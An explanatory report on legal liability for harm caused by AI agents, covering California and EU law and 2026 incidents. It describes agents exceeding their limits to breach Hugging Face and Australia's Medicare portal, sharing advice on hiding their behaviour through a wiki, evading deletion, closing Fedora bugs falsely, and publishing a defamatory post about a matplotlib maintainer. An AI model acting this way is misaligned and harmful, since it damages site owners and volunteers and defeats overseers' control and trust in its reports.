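The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. The law covers operators and developers, but probably not a host that only rented out a machine.

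The law does not by itself make anyone liable, and claimants still have to prove every part of their case, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded by blaming the AI itself. They cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02.

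TechNet, a trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the ban would keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The law answers most of that concern by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. An operator such as Iris cannot defend herself by blaming the agent, but she can still make the similar argument that nobody could have expected it to act as it did. Unlike with the banned defence, she would then face questions about what she knew and which precautions she took.

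### The developer

A developer knows its model's weaknesses and sets the agent's default behaviour, so it can prevent harm across thousands of operators at once.

According to the Taskforce, a company that builds a tool for a narrow purpose is likely to be liable for its faults, while a company that builds a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. On this view, a firm that sold a "network indexing agent" with no speed limit would have a weak defence. The company whose model Iris connected to free software would have a better one, because the model is general-purpose and people also use it to write poems and plan holidays.

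Developers are also unlikely to be liable for deliberate misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. Someone who creates a "source of danger" can owe a duty to the people it harms. The Taskforce compared a general-purpose AI developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model can do much more widespread harm. Unlike a knife, Iris's agent also chose its own way of carrying out an innocent request.

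The Taskforce has not entirely settled its position on autonomy. It considers liability highly likely for autonomous acts that were foreseeable, but accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for very autonomous systems without developing the law further. Greater freedom for an agent strengthens the moral case against its developer, but may also make it harder to identify a particular careless decision.

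Publishing safety updates can increase a developer's risk of liability, because it may suggest the developer has taken on responsibility for the harm the updates address. The Taskforce cited *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers of open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to its users because they actively controlled the code. A&O Shearman reply that failing to publish updates would be even riskier. Volunteers have reason to be wary of this argument, because many of them maintain open-source software themselves.

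JPMorgan's terms leave customers with the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Such a term may stop an operator from recovering a cloud bill from the developer, but it does not bind a DN42 member who never agreed to it.

American claimants can also argue that a product had a defective design, often by showing that a safer one was feasible. A default limit on outgoing probes would be a good candidate for a safer design. But courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and they generally don't allow such claims for purely economic losses.

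### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An agent already on sale by then stays under the 1985 rules, unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

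Any natural person (a human being, not a company) can claim for damage that a defective product caused, even if they did not buy anything. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning in the manual does not remove a defect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

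The Directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can make the same presumption if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A volunteer would therefore not have to explain how a language model works. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

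A contract cannot limit these rights, and the operator's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. These are substantial advantages, but they apply only to certain kinds of loss:

| What a volunteer lost | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A router used at home, or partly for work | Yes |
| A router that belongs to an association or company | No, only people can claim |
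| Private files or settings that the agent erased | Yes, unless a backup restores them at no cost |
| Files used even partly for work | No |
| A day without a connection, with nothing broken | No, this is pure economic loss |
| Evenings spent arguing with the agent | No |
| Privacy, after an agent published a profile | No, but data protection law may help |

The May agent caused only the kind of loss in the second-to-last row. The old rules also excluded property damage below €500. The new Directive drops that threshold, which helps hobbyists because most home routers cost much less.

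The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which particularly affects hobbyists' agents. If Iris connects a paid model to free software from a volunteer project, the project is exempt. Iris is not liable as a manufacturer either, because she did not supply the agent commercially. The claimant could still sue the company that sells access to the model, but would have to show that the model itself was defective. If the defect was in the free software, perhaps nobody is liable under the Directive.

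Liability is simpler for a commercial product. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if it bought the model from someone else. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make other claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants the EU to return to the subject. The Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to revive the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Volunteers are more likely to face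 a saturated connection than physical damage, so the withdrawn proposal might have helped them more than the Directive will.

### The host

Hosts are attractive defendants because they can disconnect a machine within minutes and usually have money. Suppose a volunteer complains to a host two hours into a 24-hour flood of traffic and includes a log showing the source address. If the host could reasonably have acted within an hour but does nothing, the volunteer could argue that it is responsible for the damage done in the remaining 21 hours.

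However, the law does not generally require people to prevent harm by others. The main exceptions apply to those who created the danger, took responsibility for it or had control over the person who caused it. A host has some control because it can switch off the agent's machine, but it did not choose the agent or its task. The Taskforce's remark about failing to prevent misuse concerns people who develop or deploy AI, and a company that rents out an ordinary server does neither.

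A host's acceptable use policy does not help the volunteer much, because the volunteer is not a party to it. English law lets outsiders enforce a contract term that was meant to benefit them, but companies routinely exclude that right. If a host ever had to compensate a volunteer, it would probably use the policy to recover the money from its customer.

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects a hosting company from liability for information it stores for a customer, as long as it does not know of illegal activity or acts quickly once it does. The Act protects companies that only carry traffic for others too, and it imposes no general duty on either kind of company to monitor its customers. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for unlawful content, so it is uncertain how they apply to a program that floods a router. A precise complaint would at least make it hard for the host to deny that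 it knew.

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. It would probably protect a host whose customer's agent published an insulting article. It is a poor fit for a flood of probes, which harms the volunteer who receives it through volume rather than content. The host would then have to argue that it owed the volunteer no duty.

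Making hosts pay for every complaint they ignored would also hurt volunteers. Many of them rent servers for Tor relays or DN42 routers, which can attract complaints too. A host worried about having to pay compensation might disconnect those servers before investigating.

### Trespass to goods

Trespass to goods, which American courts call trespass to chattels, protects people's possession and use of their movable property. It is useful when an agent interferes with a machine without breaking it, but in California the owner has to show some harm.

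The Supreme Court of California established this for electronic messages in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 staff addresses over 21 months. Intel told him to stop, and he evaded its attempts to block him. The emails didn't damage Intel's computers or slow them down. Intel argued that they had distracted its employees and that technical staff had spent time trying to block them.

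The court ruled for Hamidi. Using a small part of somebody's computer is not enough for liability. The owner must lose its use for long enough "that it is possible to estimate the loss". Staff time did not count, because a company does not own its employees' time as property. The cost of blocking the emails did not count either, since otherwise anyone could create an injury by spending money to prevent one.

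The hours DN42's members spent on the May agent are very similar to the hours Intel's staff lost. The members received unwelcome messages on a system that worked as intended, so in California they would have had no claim in trespass.

A real flood would be different. In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), which the Supreme Court cited with approval, there was sufficient harm because an automated program searching a telephone company's system for access codes tied up so many lines that some customers could not make calls. A volunteer whose connection fails for a day has a similar complaint, and can claim in trespass even if the router is undamaged. California is therefore more favourable than England to someone who has lost only the use of a connection.

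Courts have also considered what would happen if others copied the defendant. In 2000, a company called Bidder's Edge was sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, between 1 and 2 per cent of all the requests eBay received. A federal court ordered it to stop, partly because eBay's systems might fail if other companies did the same. A volunteer network could make this argument about agents, which are easy to copy, but the argument would support an order to stop, not a claim for money.

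Reading data without changing it is not enough for trespass in California. Severson & Werson describe a later case in which defendants copied private legal and medical files. The owners could still use the files, so they had no claim in trespass. An agent that read a router's settings and left them unchanged would not have caused this kind of harm, though its operator might have committed a computer offence.

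In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), the English High Court applied trespass to software, holding Saudi Arabia liable for infecting the phones of a critic of its government with the spyware Pegasus. The infection was deliberate, and a commentator on the UK Human Rights Blog knows of no case about software that entered a system by accident. An older decision, *National Coal Board v Evans* (1951), suggests that trespass requires fault. A contractor's digger damaged an electric cable that the contractor had no reason to know was there, and the Court of Appeal held that this was not trespass.

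California also requires the interference to be intentional, so Iris could reply, as in a criminal case, that she never intended the probes. If a court treats the agent as her tool, the claimant could argue that its probes were her deliberate acts, much as a person who starts a machine intends it to move. This argument is strongest if she knew the agent would scan.

### Could liability be strict?

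A person who is strictly liable for harm has to pay for it even if they were not careless. People cite the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) for this. John Rylands had a reservoir built for his cotton mill, and the water broke through old mineshafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not known that the shafts led there, but he had to pay. Lord Blackburn's rule covered anyone who brings onto their land, and keeps there, "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes".

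The UK Human Rights Blog considers whether the rule might suit an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment. One reason to extend it is that outsiders can rarely discover why an AI system did something, so they may be unable to prove carelessness. It also seems fairer for the person who benefits from a risky activity to bear the loss than for a stranger to bear it.

The author nevertheless thinks a new strict liability rule is unlikely, because most reported incidents could support a negligence claim. Courts have also narrowed *Rylands* since the nineteenth century. It now applies mainly to isolated escapes from land, and only when the type of harm was foreseeable.

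The comparison is weaker still for agents on volunteer networks, because Iris sent her agent out to do a job on other people's machines; it did not escape like water from a reservoir. A broader rule in French law might fit better. It makes people liable for damage done by things in their keeping, but it is uncertain whether software counts as a "thing".

British product law is strict too, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software on its own. The Act could apply to a robot lawnmower that drove over a neighbour's antenna, but probably not to an agent on a rented server. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is due to review this gap.

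### One day's flood, in pounds

Maya, another invented member of DN42, lives in Leeds and has a 100-megabit connection at home. Iris's agent scans the network with no speed limit and fills Maya's line with probes for 24 hours, about 1,080 gigabytes in total. Her router crashes while saving its settings and never starts again.

Maya buys another router for £60 and spends £25 on mobile data. She also spends 8 unpaid hours finding the cause and blocking the probes, and another 12 rebuilding her settings on the new router. At an assumed £30 an hour, those 20 hours are worth £600, which brings the total to £685.

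What she could recover depends on the law. The table compares her claim in Leeds with the claims she might have if she lived in France or California and had suffered the same losses:

| Loss | England: negligence, against Iris | France: the Directive, against the developer | California: trespass, against Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router, £60 | Yes, less something for its age | Yes, less something for its age | Yes, less something for its age |
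| 12 hours of rebuilding, £360 | Arguable as a repair cost | Depends on French rules for valuing her time | Arguable as a repair cost |
| Mobile data, £25 | Yes, if she needed it because the router broke | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, for loss of use |
| 8 hours of diagnosis and blocking, £240 | Mostly no | Mostly no | Not the time spent blocking |

In England she would have to prove that Iris was careless, as well as proving her loss. In France she would have to prove the loss and that the product was defective, and in California the loss and that the interference was intentional.

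In England, Maya's best realistic result is £445, if the court compensates her for all 12 hours she spent rebuilding. She has some chance of this, because English courts often measure damage to property by the reasonable cost of repair, even if the owner did the work. If the court gives her nothing for her time, she gets £85. If the router had survived, she would probably get nothing in negligence, because the loss from a saturated connection alone is purely economic.

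Iris might also argue that Maya was partly to blame for using an old router without updates. If the court agreed and cut the damages by a quarter, they would fall from £445 to about £334.

Suppose the court charges Maya £130 in fees, which Iris has to repay if she loses, and neither of them hires a lawyer. If Maya's chance of winning and being paid is p, the claim breaks even when p × award = (1 − p) × £130. She needs a chance of at least 23 per cent for an award of £445, and 60 per cent for £85.

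That calculation leaves out Maya's time. If she has an even chance of receiving £445, the claim is worth £157.50 on average, after allowing for the fees she would lose if it failed. Preparing it might take 15 hours, which works out at £10.50 an hour. Iris lives in Lisbon, so if she refused to pay, Maya would have to ask a Portuguese court to enforce the judgment.

Suing the other possible defendants would be harder. The developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it owed Maya no duty, and British product law probably doesn't cover its software. Suing the host is worth considering only if Maya sent it a clear complaint before the router failed.

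Suing makes more financial sense if many members suffer the same damage. Forty claims of £445 come to £17,800, and one expert's report could support all of them. The EU Directive lets someone bring a claim on behalf of several injured people where EU or national law provides for it, which would suit a registered association.

If Maya acts alone, she should probably write to Iris first, enclosing the receipt for the router and an extract from her logs. The letter takes an hour and costs almost nothing, and an embarrassed student may well pay £60 for a router without a court order.

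## What changes when the company that built the agent is also running it?

A company that runs an agent it built cannot blame an unknown user for what the agent does. It has the logs and can afford to pay damages. But the people affected may have to wait for the company to tell them what happened, and it is still hard to prove that anyone meant harm.

The main examples come from OpenAI. In 2026, during training and testing, many of its agents went beyond the limits it had set for them and acted on other people's systems.

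### The wiki in Graz

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers. News reports called it a German website, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that Helmut Leitner runs it from Graz, Austria. TechSpot also corrects the mistaken belief that it is connected with the German Wikipedia.

From May to early July 2026, agents working on timed research tasks for OpenAI used DseWiki as a message board, where they left one another answers and advice on hiding their behaviour. Reuters reported this on 4 September, based on work by Nightingale, a group of independent researchers. The group counted more than 15,000 agent edits on DseWiki, and about 18,000 across six wikis.

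A moderator deleted the agents' pages by hand every evening for weeks. *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* (Hesse, 2026) reports that at the peak the agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator removed about 100. The agents responded by making backup copies on other pages. They also replaced the home page with lists of links nine times, and somebody had to restore it each time. Cornelißen puts the total at about 4,600 new pages, while the wiki's human users had written 2,640 in 25 years.

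At half a minute per page, checking and deleting 4,600 pages takes about 38 hours. That comes to about €1,150 at €30 an hour, but courts seldom compensate unpaid time. A court could also hardly value the loss of open editing, which Leitner ended on 4 September. Anyone who wants to edit DseWiki now has to ask him for a password.

### When did OpenAI know?

The German wiki's moderator was already deleting the agents' pages in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that nobody noticed until late August, which is true only of the agents' identity. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name.

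OpenAI seems to have known much earlier than the public. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers concluded that staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes a summary that puts the fall in activity a day after OpenAI found out. The posts the researchers collected end on 2 July, so if the researchers are right, OpenAI knew roughly nine weeks before Reuters published the story.

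Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had been transparent and denied claims that its legal team had advised against investigating. Neither statement addresses when the company knew.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. In a statement on X, the company described the case as misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. It promised to publish its own framework within weeks. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that the case also led the company to admit that its incident reporting needed to improve.

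### How many others were there?

Outsiders found many of the next cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the Reuters report. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026) reports that by 10 September researchers had found traces of agents on more than 20 other websites, including universities' link shorteners and RubyGems, a directory of software packages for the Ruby programming language. One of the smallest sites was a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, according to Fortune (2026).

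OpenAI was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of its own records, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

On 1 October the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security published detailed findings on activity between March and 20 September at 55 websites, including the FBI's crime data site and the Mayo Clinic's. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that most of the data the agents collected was public, but that they had also tried to create accounts. OpenAI replied that much of the activity was "routine research tasks" using public information. Asymmetric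 had worked for only a few days, using public data, and no outside expert had yet confirmed its results. Its 55 websites may overlap with the organisations that OpenAI notified, so the two figures cannot be added together.

On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent the foundation's servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) says the foundation discovered this itself.

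### Reading, rule-breaking and break-ins

Many headlines described all this activity as hacking, but much of it was not:

| Conduct | Examples | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | Pages of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau | Usually lawful, unless the volume disrupts the site |
| Breaking a site's rules | Thousands of unwanted pages on DseWiki; creating an account where the terms forbid automated sign-up | Removal, and perhaps a claim for breach of contract |
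| Breaching a system | Australia's Medicare portal; Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models | An offence in many countries if somebody intended the access |

OpenAI said its agents had not used SEC credentials, reached non-public information or changed anything at the agency, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. In Australia, however, agents reached non-public information in June and gained the ability to write to file servers, according to Nolan's (2026) *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*.

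DseWiki is harder to classify. OpenAI disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki*. It has a good argument for most of the edits, because illegal access under the EU's minimum rules requires infringing a security measure, and the wiki let anyone edit without a password. But the Nightingale researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which an expert consulted by Reuters regarded as attempted hacking. The edits and the tampering should be assessed separately under the law, even though the same group of agents may have been responsible for both.

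The Wikimedia case shows why volunteers should watch for surges in traffic as well as break-ins. Januschewsky does not consider it a successful hack, but WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) describes a massive increase in traffic. A fraction of that load could take a small site offline, even if no agent gained access to private data.

### What becomes simpler

DN42's volunteers had a username and an email address that may have belonged to someone else. In the cases that OpenAI has confirmed, the volunteers can at least complain to a known company that both built and ran the agent. The host may still be a separate company. Stanciuc reports that public server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

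A company that both builds and runs an agent loses some of the usual defences. The developer of a general-purpose model can often argue that it could not foresee what a stranger would do with it, but here the company chose the tasks itself. The reasoning that helped Perplexity against Amazon also fits poorly, because the appeals court treated Perplexity's user as the one who entered Amazon's computers, and OpenAI's training runs had no outside user. The new EU rules on defective products add little, because these incidents happened before the rules apply and some of the models were unreleased.

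Money is less of an obstacle too. OpenAI could easily pay for Leitner's 38 hours, and this would probably cost it less than having a lawyer answer his letter. It could offer the money without admitting legal liability. A fixed hourly payment for cleaning up after an agent would suit volunteers better than a lawsuit, since most of them could prove how many pages they had deleted but not that they had lost income.

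OpenAI also has records that a hobbyist might never have kept. They should show which task an agent was working on, which sites it contacted and who was supervising it. OpenAI decides who reads them until somebody sues, at which point a court could order it to produce the relevant ones.

OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face breach shows how much that control matters. The company brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Nolan's account of the wiki case, OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days at its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. The researchers may still have done careful work, but they could not follow the evidence outside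 the period OpenAI chose.

### Waiting for the company to tell you

People whose systems an agent has entered may see nothing wrong. Even if they notice strange traffic, they may not know that it came from a company's training run, or that the same agents reached other parts of their system. The dates and the way each case became public vary widely:

| Affected site | Who runs it | How the activity became known |
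|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A technology company | It announced the breach itself, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later |
| Medicare portal | An Australian government agency | OpenAI told the government on 10 September about a breach in June |
| Wikipedia's sister projects and tools | The Wikimedia Foundation, with paid staff and many volunteers | The foundation found the activity and reported it on 5 October |
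| DseWiki | One man in Graz, with volunteer help | A moderator saw the pages in June, researchers identified the agents in late August, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters report |
| Chemistry wiki | A schoolteacher | Researchers found the edits, and the press reported them in September |

Large organisations such as Hugging Face and Wikimedia did not always hear from OpenAI first. But they had technical staff who could investigate and a public profile that made them hard for OpenAI to ignore, whereas DseWiki's volunteers needed the help of outside researchers and a news agency. The 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified may well include small sites, so these few cases do not prove that it favoured large ones.

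The size of the review helps explain why OpenAI was slow to find cases, but not why it waited after finding one. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in mid-August, Smalley reports, nearly four weeks before it told Australia. It may have wanted to establish the facts first, but a short early warning would have let the agency check its servers in the meantime.

For a volunteer site, a useful notice would list the pages and accounts involved, the dates, and anything the agents might have changed. A notice that reports only "unusual activity" would be little help to a volunteer who has to find 4,600 pages. If the site has no contact address, the company could post the notice on the site's discussion page, where the volunteers would see it.

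### Proving intent inside a company

The US offence of obtaining information requires somebody to have intended the access. Sydney Von Arx, one of the Nightingale researchers, thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted its agents to behave as they did on the wiki. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reached a similar view of other cases, in which it found that agents had resorted to hacking during ordinary data-retrieval tasks. A prosecutor could not use those tasks alone to show that anyone wanted a break-in.

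The logs from Hugging Face may not solve this problem. The agents often recognised that attacking real companies was outside their assignment, and most continued anyway, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Out of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Employees who wrote that they knew an attack was outside their assignment and then continued would be in serious trouble, but if a court treats an agent as a tool, its messages are evidence of how the tool worked. Because no agent alerted OpenAI, the logs even support the company's claim that it did not know.

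A negligence claim is more promising for later incidents, because once OpenAI had discovered the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, it could no longer say that nobody could have foreseen this kind of conduct. The company disabled the model involved, paused important parts of its training for two weeks and announced stricter controls on 18 August. Nolan reports that Transluce still found evidence of similar activity until at least 16 September.

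In Britain, recklessness can be enough for the offence of disrupting a computer, so a prosecutor could argue that the company knew of the risk and unreasonably kept taking it. The pause and the new controls would count in OpenAI's favour. The prosecutor would also have to show that the people who knew of the risk were senior enough, or had the right kind of role, for their knowledge to count as the company's. An engineer may have seen a warning that never reached whoever approved the next training run.

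### How governments responded

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most serious ones. If this duty covered the wiki case and OpenAI knew of it by 2 July, the 15 days ended by 17 July.

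The reporting duty probably did not cover the unwanted pages on the programmers' wiki, because the Act reserves the term "serious incident" for events such as grave harm to people, property or critical infrastructure. Reports also go to the regulator, so they do not by themselves inform the people who have to clean up.

The United States had no law requiring OpenAI to disclose such incidents, as Nolan noted in September. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to the company after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer, and promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, wanted lawmakers to extend existing transparency laws to cover these events, because a voluntary framework lets each company decide what to reveal.

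Australia responded more publicly. The prime minister told reporters about the Medicare breach in late September, before OpenAI had publicised it. OpenAI apologised to the government on 28 September, about six weeks after learning of the breach, according to Smalley.

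## How can a community find out whose agent it is?

A community often can't find out whose agent it is. It can ask the account holder, but the account may be stolen or the answer may be false. The identity schemes that large companies adopted in 2025 and 2026 can show which service a request came from, but not which person started the agent, and agents built by hobbyists rarely use these schemes.

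Attribution comes before liability because liability depends on what a particular person did and knew. A volunteer cannot sue for carelessness without a defendant, and a prosecutor cannot prove the intent of someone nobody has identified. DseWiki's volunteers eventually learned which company to complain to. In two other cases from 2026, maintainers had an account name and received replies but still could not say who was responsible.

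### Fedora: an established account changes its behaviour

On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote to a long-standing contributor and copied in two of the project's mailing lists. The contributor's account seemed to be running an agent without supervision. Williamson complained of four things, according to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* and It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*:

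- The account had assigned dozens of bug reports to itself, although it did not maintain the software concerned.
- It had closed reports as soon as it proposed a fix to the software's original developers, before the fix had reached Fedora.
- It had closed other reports as "not a bug", with machine-written comments that repeated the report or sounded plausible but were wrong.
- It had submitted an incorrect change to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, and answered objections with generated text until the maintainer gave in and merged it.

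The Anaconda change was presented as a fix for a fault that made installation fail, but it altered the handling of a start-up option that seemed unrelated to the fault. The Anaconda team reverted it, but two related changes had already been released in Anaconda 45.5.

The contributor replied privately the same day, saying that someone had stolen his credentials and that he was not behind the agent. A later message said he had regained access to his accounts and named a GitHub account as his. Williamson found that this account was an hour old, and thought the messages did not sound like the ones the contributor had sent in earlier years. The contributor's record in the bug tracker goes back to at least 2016. Williamson traced the start of the odd activity to 7 April, seven weeks before he challenged it.

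He also found a second GitHub account that probably belonged to the same agent. That account had proposed changes to two other projects, including one that helps desktop tools gain administrator privileges, and he warned their maintainers. Another developer, Kevin Fenzi, removed the original account from its groups so it could no longer reassign or close reports.

Nobody established who ran the agent, what they wanted, or whether a person, an agent or both wrote the replies. Williamson had seen nothing openly malicious. The agent's first GitHub account is now disabled, and GitHub shows its name as "ghost", the placeholder for deleted users, so outsiders can no longer easily reconstruct what it did. Volunteers who suspect an agent should save copies of its pages before they report it.

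If the credentials were stolen, the contributor was a victim. Fedora's policy holds the human contributor responsible for AI-assisted work, but as It's FOSS points out, the policy could not apply to a stolen account. Fedora's developers could revert the change and withdraw the permissions without knowing whether the credentials were stolen. They would have needed to know only if they wanted to ban the contributor permanently or claim compensation.

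The case revived a debate about two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as the password. After the XZ affair of 2024, in which a trusted contributor hid a backdoor in a widely used compression program, Fedora had discussed making two-factor login compulsory but only recommended it for some packagers. Requiring it would make a stolen password less useful, but might not have stopped this agent, because much of the activity was in the bug tracker, which has its own accounts and may not support two-factor login.

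### matplotlib: the operator who stayed anonymous

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, the charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project required a human who could show they understood the change, and he had written up the task to give beginners practice.

The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

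Shambaugh could not find out whom to hold responsible. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which anyone can install on their own computer, so no single company could identify the operator or switch the agent off. He wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible".

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The operator had switched between models from several developers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. They said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and had only told the agent afterwards to "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it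 running for six more days.

Shambaugh's last post on the affair, which the AI Incident Database reproduces under *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), gives his odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post by itself | 75% | 59 hours of continuous activity; long posts written too fast for a person; a personality file telling it "Don't stand down" |
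| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have invented the file, and could send the agent messages throughout |
| A human wrote it and there was no real agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent do this before; many "agents" on MoltBook were people |

These estimates come only from Shambaugh, who was the post's target, but he gives evidence for and against each. The explanation affects what a claimant would have to prove. An operator who ordered the post is answerable for it much as an author would be, while one who did not could argue that nobody could have expected it. Leaving the post online after learning of it would probably count against the operator either way. In all three cases, Shambaugh would need the operator's name to sue, and the AI Incident Database lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

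A court order might have helped identify the agent's owner, though few volunteers would pay a lawyer to seek one. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make a platform hand over its records, and English courts can make similar orders. GitHub's records might contain only a throwaway email address. The companies that supplied the models may have payment details, which are harder to fake, but the claimant would first have to learn which companies they were.

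Shambaugh got much of what he wanted without learning the operator's name. He said publicly that he was not upset and that the operator could contact him anonymously. He later asked for the agent to be shut down, and its account went quiet. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. To stop an agent, a community needs to reach its operator, and a pseudonym with a working mailbox may be enough for that, since the community needs a legal name only if it wants to sue.

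### Four ways to get the wrong answer

| What goes wrong | Where it may have happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else is using the account | Fedora, if the claim of theft is true | Two-factor login; checking with the holder through an older contact |
| The operator hides | matplotlib | A contact that a person answers; a court order |
| A human poses as an agent | Suspected at DN42 and matplotlib, never proved | The same rules for both |
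| An agent poses as a human | Suspected on Wikipedia, where HermeneuticMind used household connections | Limits on what any new account can do |

People may pose as agents as a joke, or to insult somebody and blame the software. An early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that humans pretending to be bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on MoltBook, the social network for agents.

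An agent's word is weak evidence too, as Wikipedia's editors found when TomWikiAssist named its supposed owner.

### Do agents identify themselves?

Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 products for the AI Agent Index. Most had no documented disclosure practice, and six explicitly imitated people's traffic by presenting themselves as the Chrome browser and connecting from home or local addresses. Browser Use, whose agent works through websites, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally left disclosure to those businesses.

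In the AI Agent Index's snapshot, which its *Further Details* dates to 31 December 2025, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. Other companies have started signing theirs since.

### How a signed web request works

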